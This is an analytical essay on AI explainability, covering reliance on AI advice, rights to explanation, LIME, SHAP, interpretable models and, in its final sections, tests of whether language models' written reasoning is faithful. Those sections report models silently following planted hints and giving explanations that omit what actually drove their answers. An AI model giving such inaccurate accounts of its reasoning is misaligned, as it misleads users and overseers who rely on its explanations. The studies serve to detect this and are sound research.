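Buijsman's main example of people failing to benefit from good advice is an experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, reported in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues, 2023). Among the half of the 200 participants who saw no explanations, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9% after they saw the AI's answers.

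Buijsman presents this as a failure to use an accurate model. The model was right 86% of the time in general, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews shown to participants so that its advice was right on only half of them. The experiment therefore cannot show that an accurate model made decisions worse.

The experiment does show that people were bad at telling good advice from bad. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer about 30% of the time if it was right and about 28% if it was wrong. A second group saw the same kind of advice with the most influential words highlighted. They switched 39% of the time when the AI was right and about 31% when it was wrong, and their accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3%. This part of the results, which Buijsman doesn't mention, supports Buijsman's second premise, but only very modestly, because the two groups' final accuracy did not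 differ significantly.

#### The recruiters

The other central example is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, judging only the candidates' mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua could check their answers because the applications used data from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths. Recruiters were randomly assigned either no AI or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was.

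| AI assistance | Recruiters' correct decisions | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Less accurate | about 75.4% | about 75% |
| More accurate | about 74.4% | about 85% |
| Near-perfect | about 85% | over 99% |

Recruiters with the less accurate AI spent about 30 seconds on each application, and those with the more accurate one about 19. Dell'Acqua concludes that people are tempted to stop paying attention when an AI is good, and Buijsman cites the study as a case of better AI leading to worse decisions. But the gap of one percentage point could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a score that also took the recruiters' confidence into account, those with the less accurate AI led by more, though the difference was only borderline significant. Recruiters did no worse with either AI than without one.

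Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The more accurate AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, but the recruiters using it were right only 74% of the time. They must have overruled far more right recommendations than wrong ones. Collins argues that the firm should remove the recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one. The study can't show whether that would work better than giving them explanations, because none of the recruiters received one.

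#### Would explanations fix it?

People adjust poorly to how accurate a model is. In another experiment that Buijsman cites, participants who had read that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and those who had read that it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time. In a 2023 study, consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem did 23% worse than consultants working without it, but GPT-4 lacked information it needed for that problem, so the harm came from the model's inaccuracy.

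None of this shows that explanations would help, and Buijsman admits that most experiments with them have found little or no improvement. Buijsman argues that the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of real understanding, because participants got no better at predicting the model's outputs and so hadn't come to understand it better. This may be true, but it means that most of the existing evidence can't count against the claim that understanding would help, and a hospital choosing a system today can still only use the kinds of explanation that already exist.

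Some results are more encouraging. Buijsman mentions two studies in which explanations designed to make an answer easy to check reduced overreliance. In a third, people solved puzzles with a chatbot. Those who got answers without explanations relied on it more than those who got both, and kept relying on it when it started making more mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but people were no better at overruling wrong advice.

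The premise that explanations help developers repair mistakes has a similar gap. Engineers could see why Tesla's software mistook the moon for a traffic light, but most errors are subtler, and Buijsman expects explanations to help with those. Even a developer who knows the cause of an error often has no better option than to retrain the model on different data. Researchers can now change specific parts of some networks, but they can't always predict the side effects. The case for explanations is stronger for people who accept the facts behind a decision but want to challenge its reasoning, because they can't do that unless someone tells them what the reasoning was.

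Buijsman also accepts that, because the argument rests on outcomes, it gives no reason to reject a black box that leads to better final decisions despite these problems.

### Reasons owed to the person affected

The rights-based arguments are meant to hold even then. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. In Buijsman's account, the argument goes roughly like this:

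1. People have a right to represent their own interests when institutions make important decisions about them.
2. To do so, they must be able to plan around the rules beforehand and to challenge mistakes and unfairness afterwards.
3. They can do neither without knowing how the institution reaches its decisions.
4. People therefore have a right to an explanation.

Bram Vaassen bases a similar conclusion on autonomy, the ability to shape one's life according to one's own goals. An applicant who wants to buy a house in two years can save, pay off her cards or move to a cheaper town. If she doesn't know what affects the bank's decision, she has to guess which of these would help, even if the bank's predictions about her are usually right.

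Seth Lazar instead bases his case for explanations on power. He argues that AI systems create new power over people and strengthen existing power, and that in a democracy those who hold power must exercise it through legitimate procedures and with proper authority. He sees explanations as part of what makes that power legitimate. In his view, even a system that produced the best possible outcomes for everyone would fall short if the people subject to it could not hold it in check. This argument applies most clearly to a benefits office or a court, and is harder to apply to a radiologist whose patient has come for help and can ask for a second opinion.

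One reply is that people could have these protections without explanations of individual outputs. An institution could publish what its system is for, what it optimises, how often it is wrong, and whether it treats groups differently. Buijsman, who has proposed such a scheme, thinks it lets people challenge the system as a whole but not a mistake in their own case. For example, an applicant might accept the bank's model overall but correctly believe that it misjudged her.

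*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes several objections to a right to explanation. Some critics say it would demand more transparency than anyone expects of service industries, public policy or even good science, which is the double-standard objection applied to whole institutions. Others say that the available explanations can miss what really made the difference to a decision, or that laypeople lack the statistics and specialist knowledge to use them. The last two objections are to today's explanations, so they would not release a bank from its duty if it could explain its decisions in a way that applicants could use.

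Other critics doubt that self-advocacy alone can support the right. According to Huang and Grote, they think the right needs either a more basic foundation or a second principle alongside self-advocacy, such as Lazar's account of legitimacy. A patient in a coma, for example, can't advocate for herself, yet her family would expect the hospital to give reasons for withdrawing treatment. An applicant whom a bank refused for something she can never change has little to plan, but the bank may still owe her an answer. These critics could accept that the right exists but disagree with Vredenburgh about its basis. The basis matters in practice because a right based on self-advocacy requires information that the applicant can use, while one based on legitimacy might be satisfied by reasons that a court or regulator examines on her behalf.

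### From "better with an explanation" to "no use without one"

Even if all the arguments for explanations succeed, it doesn't follow that institutions should stop using black boxes. That conclusion also requires that nothing else can provide what explanations provide, and that people lose more without explanations than they gain from the model.

If outcomes matter most, whether the second premise is true depends on the facts of each use. A hospital with too few radiologists has to compare a black-box model with the alternative, which may be a long wait followed by a tired doctor's judgement. Buijsman believes nobody can yet explain these models properly, so a strict requirement to explain them would keep them out of every high-risk setting, including those where they would save lives.

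Rights are harder to trade for accuracy. On one view, which Buijsman takes from John Rawls, a trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. Others hold that defendants must have the chance to speak and present evidence even when the court would reach the right verdict without it. Most people would not give up that chance for a slightly more accurate verdict, so a strict requirement for explanations seems reasonable for decisions that resemble a trial, such as stopping someone's benefits for suspected fraud. A patient with a suspicious X-ray mainly wants the doctors to find the cancer. If someone told her that the better detector was a black box, she could still choose it, and a ban meant to protect her autonomy would take that choice away.

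### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Buijsman proposes a way to keep many of the benefits of black boxes without giving up explanations. What an institution must be able to explain is the final decision. A black box may contribute to it, as long as people can give the reasons for the decision without referring to the black box. That rules out the most common arrangement, in which the model proposes a decision and a person approves or rejects it. Buijsman gives three examples of better ones:

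- **Sepsis:** an AI system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best tell them apart. Doctors run the tests and base their diagnosis on the results, which they know how to interpret.
- **Breast screening:** in a Swedish study, one radiologist and an AI system read each mammogram independently, replacing the usual two radiologists. If either flagged a possible cancer, the woman had further tests. This saved a good deal of work and found more cancers.
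- **Insurance:** a model scores health insurance claims, and the company pays those with high scores automatically. An employee examines all the others without any help from AI, so a person can explain every rejection.

Combining independent human and AI judgements may also improve accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports this improvement using data from earlier experiments, including one on deceptive hotel reviews. But combining judgements does not by itself explain the result.

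The black box still has influence in all three examples. If the sepsis system never suggests the right test, the doctors' explanation of their diagnosis will be true but will leave out why they didn't look further. If only the AI flags a woman's mammogram, she may spend anxious weeks waiting for tests, and nobody can tell her why the AI flagged it. The insurance employees know that they receive only claims the model didn't approve, which could make them suspicious of honest ones. Buijsman mentions that the company presents these claims to employees as complicated cases that need human attention, and that it pays a sizeable share of the claims in the end.

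A bank could copy the insurance company by lending automatically to applicants with high scores and passing the others to loan officers, who wouldn't see the score and would have to give their own reasons for refusing. The bank would have to pay for the officers' time, and it would lose the model's help with its most difficult cases. If it instead refused everyone below its 86% threshold, refusals would depend only on the model's output, and the bank couldn't explain them without explaining the model.

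## Explanations computed from a model: how they work and what they cannot show

A bank that refuses everyone below its neural network's 86% threshold has to extract its reasons from the network. Software can attempt this for almost any model, usually by running the model many times on altered versions of the applicant's data and recording how the output changes. Most such tools produce a feature attribution, which gives each input (a "feature", such as income or the number of late payments) a score for how much it raised or lowered the output. Papers on the two most common tools, LIME and SHAP, together have over 100,000 citations, according to Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) in *Rule of Thumb*.

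### LIME: a simple formula fitted around one case

A complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case, much as a winding road looks straight over a few metres. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME on this idea. It needs the case and a way to run the model, but no access to the model's insides. It works in five steps:

1. Break the case into parts that people recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
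2. Make thousands of altered copies by removing parts at random, for example by greying out patches.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight, which shrinks quickly the more the copy differs from the original.
5. Fit a formula that adds up a handful of the parts and matches the recorded outputs as closely as possible, above all for the copies with high weights.

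LIME searches for the formula that minimises the sum of *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² over all copies *z*, where *f*(*z*) is the model's output for a copy, *g*(*z*) is the formula's output and *π*(*z*) is the copy's weight. The numbers in that formula are the explanation. For example, if a model predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

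LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test messages. LIME showed that the program relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them from the atheism group. The program would have failed on messages from anywhere else.

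Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two cases where LIME fails. If a model calls a photo "retro" because of its sepia tone, no list of patches can explain that, because the whole photo is sepia. If the model's output changes erratically even among close copies of the input, no simple sum will fit. The software can still measure how well the formula matched the copies and warn the user of a poor fit.

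### SHAP: dividing up the difference from the average

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which explains a model's output using a method from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides up the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output. If the average predicted chance of repayment is 91% and one applicant's is 83%, SHAP divides the difference of −8 percentage points among that applicant's features.

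Let *n* be the number of features. For any group *S* of features, let *v*(*S*) be the average output when the features in *S* keep the applicant's values and the others vary as they do among other people. The share of feature *i* is then:

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* of features that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in the group. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when feature *i* joins the group. The first bracket weights the groups so that the sum equals the average change in the expected output when feature *i* is revealed, taken over all the orders in which the applicant's features could be revealed one at a time.

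Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way to divide the gap that has three properties: the shares add up to the whole gap, a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME with its usual settings violates the first or the third property.

The exact calculation needs an average for every possible group of features, and 20 features form more than a million groups, so SHAP uses a sample of them. The most widely used version also simplifies each average. It fills in the features outside *S* with values from other people, as if the features were unrelated, although ideally it would average over real people who share the applicant's values for the features in *S*. As a result, it may run the model on a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history.

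### Gradients, rules and similar cases

Gradient methods need access to the model's internals. They calculate how fast the output rises or falls as each input changes slightly. For an image, this gives a number for every pixel, and colouring the pixels by these numbers produces a heatmap. Raw gradients are often noisy, so some versions average them over slightly altered copies of the image, and others add them up along a path from a blank image to the real one.

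A heatmap shows which parts of an image affected the output but not how. Rudin prints two heatmaps for a photo of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "flute", and they look almost the same. Researchers usually publish only the heatmap for the correct label, which hides this problem. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over the left lung doesn't learn whether the model responded to the outline of a nodule or to a rib that crosses it.

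The inventors of LIME proposed anchors in 2018. An anchor is a rule that fits the applicant, such as "income below $20,000 and more than two late payments". Each anchor has a precision, which is the share of people fitting the rule who get the same output as the applicant, and a coverage, which is the share of all people who fit the rule.

Software can also present similar past cases as an explanation, such as five earlier X-rays with their confirmed diagnoses. A nearest-neighbour model predicts whatever happened to the most similar people in its records, so those people are the reason for its output. But if the model is a neural network, the similarity between the cases may not have affected its output.

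### Two lenders with different rules

These explanations can leave out a lot. For example, Lender A approves applicants only if their income and debt are both acceptable, while Lender B approves them if either is. The four combinations of acceptable or unacceptable income and debt are equally common. Both lenders refuse an applicant whose income and debt are both unacceptable.

Lender A approves a quarter of all applicants, so the expected output starts at 0.25. If SHAP adds the applicant's income first, the expected output falls to 0 and adding her debt changes nothing, so income contributes −0.25 and debt contributes 0. If SHAP adds debt first, the two values swap. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature −0.125.

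Lender B approves three quarters of applicants. Revealing her income lowers the expected output from 0.75 to 0.5, because half of the people with an unacceptable income have acceptable debt. Revealing her debt then lowers it to 0. In this order, income gets −0.25 and debt gets −0.5. Revealing debt first swaps these values, so each feature averages −0.375.

For each lender, SHAP attributes the refusal equally to her two problems, but she would have to fix both to get a loan from A and only one to get a loan from B. The SHAP values are larger for B, the easier lender to satisfy, only because B approves more people, which puts her refusal further from the average.

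For the same applicant, suppose LIME uses each of the four combinations once. Its numbers in the table are the amounts that an acceptable income and an acceptable debt each add to the output.

| Method | Lender A (needs both) | Lender B (needs either) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.125 and −0.125 | −0.375 and −0.375 |
| LIME, all copies weighted equally | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LIME, each change cuts a copy's weight to a quarter | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
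| Gradient, if she is well short of both limits | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Anchor with 100% precision | "Income unacceptable" (or "debt unacceptable") | "Income and debt both unacceptable" |
| Counterfactual (the smallest change that alters the output) | Fix both | Fix either one |

LIME's explanations for the two lenders are either identical or very different, depending on a setting the applicant never sees. The gradients are zero because a slightly higher income would change neither decision. The anchor is more useful, since she can infer from A's rule that reducing her debt won't help while her income is too low. Only the counterfactual directly shows what she would have to change.

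### When an explanation reveals anything about the model

With two yes-or-no features, anyone can list every possible rule. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, studied what happens when the model could be almost anything. They test an explanation by narrowing down the possible models in three steps:

1. Start with every model that the bank might be using, given what is already known about it. This could be all decision trees, or only those with at most three levels of questions.
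2. Keep the models that would give this applicant the output she received.
3. Of those, keep the models for which the method would also produce the explanation she received.

An explanation is informative if the set of models left after step 3 is less complex than the set left after step 2. Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit pure noise. It is calculated by labelling randomly chosen people by coin toss, finding how closely the best model in the set can match those labels, and averaging over many repetitions. If the set matches coin tosses just as well after the explanation as before, the explanation has put no real limit on how the model may treat anyone else.

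An explanation can be true and still worthless by this test. "Your application was refused because your score was 83%" is faithful to the model, but it rules out no models that the output hadn't already ruled out. At the other extreme, if everyone knows that the model is a weighted sum, a gradient reveals the entire formula.

Günther and colleagues prove that the common methods fail the test when the set of possible models is rich enough, but that they pass with certain guarantees.

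| Explanation | Why it fails for complex models | What makes it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The model can have this slope at the applicant's exact position and behave quite differently a tiny distance away | Slopes that are limited and change slowly, or a guarantee that the explanation hardly changes within a stated distance |
| SHAP | A large enough decision tree can fit any outputs for other people and still produce the same averages | A limit on the depth of the tree |
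| Anchor with precision below 100% | The exceptions could lie anywhere within the rule | A limit on the depth of the tree, or a rule without exceptions |
| Counterfactual | It reveals the output for only one other, imagined applicant | A limit on the depth of the tree or on how fast the output can change, or proof that no smaller change would alter it |

SHAP's failure was the least obvious, because its values depend on how the model treats people in general, not only those similar to the applicant. But for a model with 12 features, the SHAP values give only 12 equations, too few to determine the 4,095 averages they are computed from. SHAP fails even for models that add up a separate contribution from each feature, if those contributions can be arbitrarily jagged. Collecting more explanations of the same kind, however many, doesn't help.

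The fixes either rule out complicated models from the start or require the explanation to hold for a whole region of cases. A bank could, for example, guarantee that its rule has no exceptions. Günther and colleagues doubt that, without such a guarantee, these methods are suitable for auditing or would satisfy the EU AI Act.

One objection is that a local explanation is only supposed to account for one decision, so nobody should expect it to reveal the rest of the model. Günther and colleagues reply that all these methods compute their explanations by testing how the model treats other cases, and that nobody can judge a method from one explanation alone. Their reply is convincing for an auditor, who wants to know how the bank treats people in general, but less so for Lender B's applicant, who can get a loan by fixing her debt without knowing anything about other applicants.

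The theorems also concern every model a bank could conceivably use, and a real trained network may be much smoother. Günther and colleagues mention accurate image models whose slopes change slowly. Their test gives only a yes or no answer, and they leave open how simple a model must be for its explanations to be useful in practice.

### Different answers on repeated runs

Researchers doubted these methods long before this proof. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified several sources of uncertainty in LIME. From 2020 onwards, Slack and others showed that a dishonest provider could manipulate explanations by exploiting the unrealistic inputs that LIME and SHAP feed into a model. The provider can change how the model treats combinations of features that no real applicant has, which alters the explanation without changing any real decision. In 2022 Krishna and colleagues reported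 that different methods often disagree about the same output.

SHAP can rank features differently when it is run again on the same model and applicant. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of model on four datasets. They ran SHAP five times for each applicant, each time filling in omitted features from a different random sample of 100 people. On a set of 45,000 credit records with ten features, one of the neural networks gave the least stable results: the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs for the same applicant. A more careful sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, the top-ranked feature stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs.

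The scores hardly changed, but several features had almost the same score, so tiny changes were enough to reorder them. This matters because people mostly read the ranking, not the scores. A US lender that takes its "principal reasons" from the top of a SHAP list could give the same applicant different reasons on different days. It could also rerun the software until it got a list it preferred. A confident prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation either.

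The obvious remedies only partly work. Fixing the random sample would make the list repeatable but no more correct. Replacing the sample with a small set of typical people, a standard option in the software, also made SHAP much steadier. But on the large credit dataset, the top three features then usually differed substantially from those obtained with the full data. Larger samples help but take longer to process, and a single round of explanations for 9,000 applicants took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor. They recommend that institutions run SHAP repeatedly and report how much the results vary.

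### Misleading scores and the defence of SHAP

Another criticism applies even to exact SHAP values, so more computing power would not resolve it. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the example of a model with two yes-or-no inputs. If the first input is yes, the output is always 1. If it is no, the output is 1.5 when the second is yes and −0.5 when the second is no. When both inputs are yes, the first alone determines the output, yet its SHAP value is 0, while the second, which makes no difference in this case, gets 0.25.

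The zero comes from two effects that cancel out. Revealing the first input alone raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, but revealing it after the second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. Létoffé and colleagues construct similar cases for models whose outputs change smoothly, so the problem isn't limited to toy models with yes-or-no inputs.

They propose to keep Shapley's formula but change what it divides up. A group of features counts as 1 if fixing those features guarantees the output, and as 0 otherwise. The first input in their example then gets 1 and the second gets 0, as it should. But the corrected scores still don't distinguish the two lenders. Lender A refuses anyone who fails either test and lender B refuses only those who fail both, yet each failed test scores 0.5 at both lenders. Any method that shares out a fixed total and treats interchangeable features alike will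 have this problem.

Létoffé and colleagues used eleven datasets to compare the five top-ranked features under the old and corrected scores. The average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.84 for a small dataset about flowers to 0 for images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the old and corrected scores are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the simplest datasets but fair for most of the others.

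Létoffé and colleagues quote researchers who acknowledge SHAP's limitations but defend it by citing its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its role in discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé's team replies that popularity does not establish rigour and that the main conclusions of such studies need reassessment. SHAP did fairly well in a test by Rawal and colleagues, who compared the passages of court judgments that several methods rated as important with those that people had marked. On a scale where random guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect match 1, SHAP scored 0.74 and LIME 0.62. This is evidence only that SHAP's explanations seem plausible to people, because the model may have relied on passages that no person would have marked.

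A better defence is that SHAP correctly shows how the output came to differ from the average, and that people go wrong when they read this narrow result as "importance". Rawal and colleagues' method instead measures how much each feature helps someone guess the model's output. For a 30-year-old whom a model gave a 23.5% chance of diabetes, SHAP indicated that age had raised the estimate, while their method indicated that age pointed to a lower one. Both can be right because they measure different things, but a patient who saw only one of the two charts would not know that the other was possible.

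A wrong explanation matters more in some uses than in others. If LIME indicates that a program relies on the word "Posting", an engineer can remove the word, retrain the program and see what happens, so little is lost if the explanation was wrong. A refused applicant usually cannot run such a test.

### Interpretable models and what they cost

Rudin concludes that institutions should stop using black boxes for such decisions wherever they can. In the example, a points formula could describe both lenders exactly. It would give one point for an acceptable income and one for acceptable debt, with Lender A requiring two points and Lender B requiring one. The formula includes the cut-off that the SHAP values leave out, so the applicant could see at once what she needs.

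Simple models also leave less room for human error. The COMPAS tool used in US courts needs more than 130 entries for each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their data. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. But a company can hardly charge for three short rules, which may be one reason courts still buy the complicated product.

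Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, at least for tabular data whose columns mean something, such as age or debt. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms they tried differed in accuracy by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to understand the models helped much more than the choice of algorithm, because it let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated.

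The strongest interpretable models for tables today are more flexible than a points formula. A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each feature a curve and adds up the results:

score = *β* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here *β* is a starting value, and each *f* can be drawn as a graph, for example of how the score falls as late payments increase. Some versions add a few terms for pairs of features that matter in combination. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ranked six models by their errors in predicting a quantity on small datasets. A rank of 1 would mean the smallest error every time.

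| Model | Type | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a large pretrained neural network | Black box | 1.63 |
| Explainable boosting machine, a modern GAM | Interpretable | 2.26 |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | Black box | 3.30 |
| Linear regression | Interpretable | 4.33 |
| Another GAM (PyGAM) | Interpretable | 4.65 |
| Single decision tree | Interpretable | 4.78 |

The best interpretable model thus ranked above one widely used black box and below a newer one, TabPFN. Jia and colleagues also used TabPFN to find the combinations of features to include in the interpretable model. The ranks don't show how large the gaps in accuracy were, and the datasets had fewer than 2,000 records and ten features each, far fewer than a bank has.

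*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues also found little sign of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that roughly matched black boxes on several datasets and fell slightly behind XGBoost on one. However, GAMs lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many features, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes. Black-box models are also improving. In *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark with 51 tasks, recent neural networks matched or outperformed methods like XGBoost.

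Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the clear leaders at predicting quantities, but no method led consistently for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower will repay, so a lender would have to try several. However, many different models often reach nearly the same accuracy on the same data. Vidal and Ferry (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that institutions can therefore often pick one that is also easy to understand.

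Models labeled "interpretable" can still be hard to understand. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, finds that the graphs for pairs of features in modern GAMs are often so irregular that practitioners can't make sense of them or check them against what they know. This is the practical counterpart of Günther and colleagues' result that SHAP fails for additive models with jagged contributions. Koike restricts each pair's contribution to a single smooth bump. On six datasets, this was about as accurate as an ordinary GAM without pairs and came close to GAMs with them.

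For loans and other decisions based on tabular data, an interpretable model is often only slightly less accurate than a black box, and sometimes just as accurate. Even one percentage point of accuracy can be worth a lot to a bank with millions of customers, but the bank can measure the difference, and a regulator could reasonably ask to see the comparison before accepting a black box.

Interpretable models are harder to build for images and text. Rudin believes that researchers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but nobody can read a chest X-ray with a points formula. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that Rudin's advice dates from a time when institutions could choose between a black box and a readable model, and that no decision tree can replace a large language model. Leonelli proposes using the language model to extract facts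 from a document, such as a benefits application, and then reasoning from those facts with a network of probabilities that experts have drawn up and anyone can inspect. The applicant could then challenge a particular step in the reasoning. But the language model might still misread the application, and Leonelli calls the translation from text into the network's fixed categories the least certain part of the design.

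## Explanations written by language models

A benefits office could also have a language model read the application, decide whether the applicant qualifies and write the letter giving the reasons. The letter would be much easier to read than a list of SHAP values, but it would come from the same black box as the decision. Developers train language models to produce text that fits what came before it, and that training does not force the reasons in the letter to match whatever produced the decision.

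A language model writes one word or fragment at a time, and each depends on all the text so far. If the model writes about the applicant's savings before it writes "refuse", the words about savings could have influenced the decision. If it writes "refuse" first and justifies it only when someone asks, the justification could not have influenced the decision, though it may still be true, as a loan officer's recollection may be.

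The reasoning a language model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought. Reasoning models often write thousands of words of it, separately from the answer the user reads. The answer may still not depend on the written reasoning, or may depend on something the reasoning leaves out.

### Planting a hint

The most common test for this has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
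2. Ask again, but add a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "a professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. Check whether the written reasons mention the hint.

In step 3 the researchers know one thing that influenced the answer, so a faithful explanation should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the approach to a 2023 study by Turpin and others, which found that models followed such cues without mentioning them. In 2025 Chen and others reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had followed one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more faithful.

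Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Training method mattered more than model size. The exact figures are uncertain because whether a text acknowledges a hint is often debatable. Three automatic methods of judging this gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and on hints from an authority figure some of them agreed barely more often than chance. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, but a difference of fifty points is probably real.

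In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A hint told the model which option was correct.

| Model | Right answers without a hint | Followed a wrong hint | Mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
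| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

Following the hint can be defended, since a user who suggests an answer may well know it is correct, but leaving the hint out of the explanation is harder to defend. If a doctor types "I think this is pneumonia", the model may agree because of that remark and yet give only medical reasons for the diagnosis. The doctor may then mistake the response for an independent second opinion.

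Afolabi and colleagues also tried a subtler cue, in which the correct answer to every example question was option B. The explanations never mentioned this cue either, but that was not a fault, because it hardly affected the answers.

### What the reasoning contains and the answer omits

A user who sees only the final answer may miss much of what the model wrote. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer suggested by a hint. Young searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

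| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Results varied widely between models. With GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the reasoning texts contained such words, but none of its 819 answers did. With Qwen3.5-27B, the words appeared only in the reasoning in 19.6% of cases. Results also depended on the kind of hint. When models followed a professor's opinion, they mentioned it in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8% of the time, but they usually left information from an unauthorised source out of the answer.

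A word search is a crude measure because it counts texts that mention the professor only to dismiss the professor's view, and it misses paraphrases. The answers are also far shorter than the reasoning, so they leave out more of everything. Young suspects that the cause is training rather than deliberate deception, because if developers reward only correct final answers, nothing encourages the model to include its reasons in the answer. A hospital that stores only the answers discards the reasoning, which is more informative.

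### Deleting the facts that the model cites

Another test checks the reasons the model gives. If a model cites a heart defect as a reason for its diagnosis, researchers can delete the defect from the case description and ask again. If the diagnosis stays the same, the defect may not have influenced it.

Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the content of one reasoning step at a time and found that only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six other models answer 150 medical questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. Deleting a concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time, with rates ranging from 13% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 33% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Among the types of concept, symptoms had the lowest rate, at 19.2%.

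These figures are weak evidence against the explanations, because deleting a true reason can leave the decision unchanged. Lender A, in the earlier example, refuses anyone whose income or debt is unacceptable. If an applicant fails on both counts, removing either problem leaves the refusal in place, so two true reasons would count as irrelevant under this test. Medical cases are often like this. When five findings all point to the same disease, a good doctor would make the same diagnosis from any four of them.

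Bolla and colleagues found that the cited concepts mattered less when the answer was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). They suggest that models reach many right answers by shortcuts and add the medical reasons afterwards. Redundant evidence may also explain the result, since it is likely on easy questions, where right answers are more common. A model that is unsure also changes its answer more readily after any deletion, relevant or not. In one of their examples, deleting "DiGeorge syndrome" changed the answer, although the case as printed never mentions that syndrome. A better test would also delete irrelevant facts and measure how much more often deleting the cited concepts changes the answer.

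Deleting reasoning steps corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong, which Afolabi and colleagues also take as a sign that the steps were mostly rationalisation. However, ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct, and average accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

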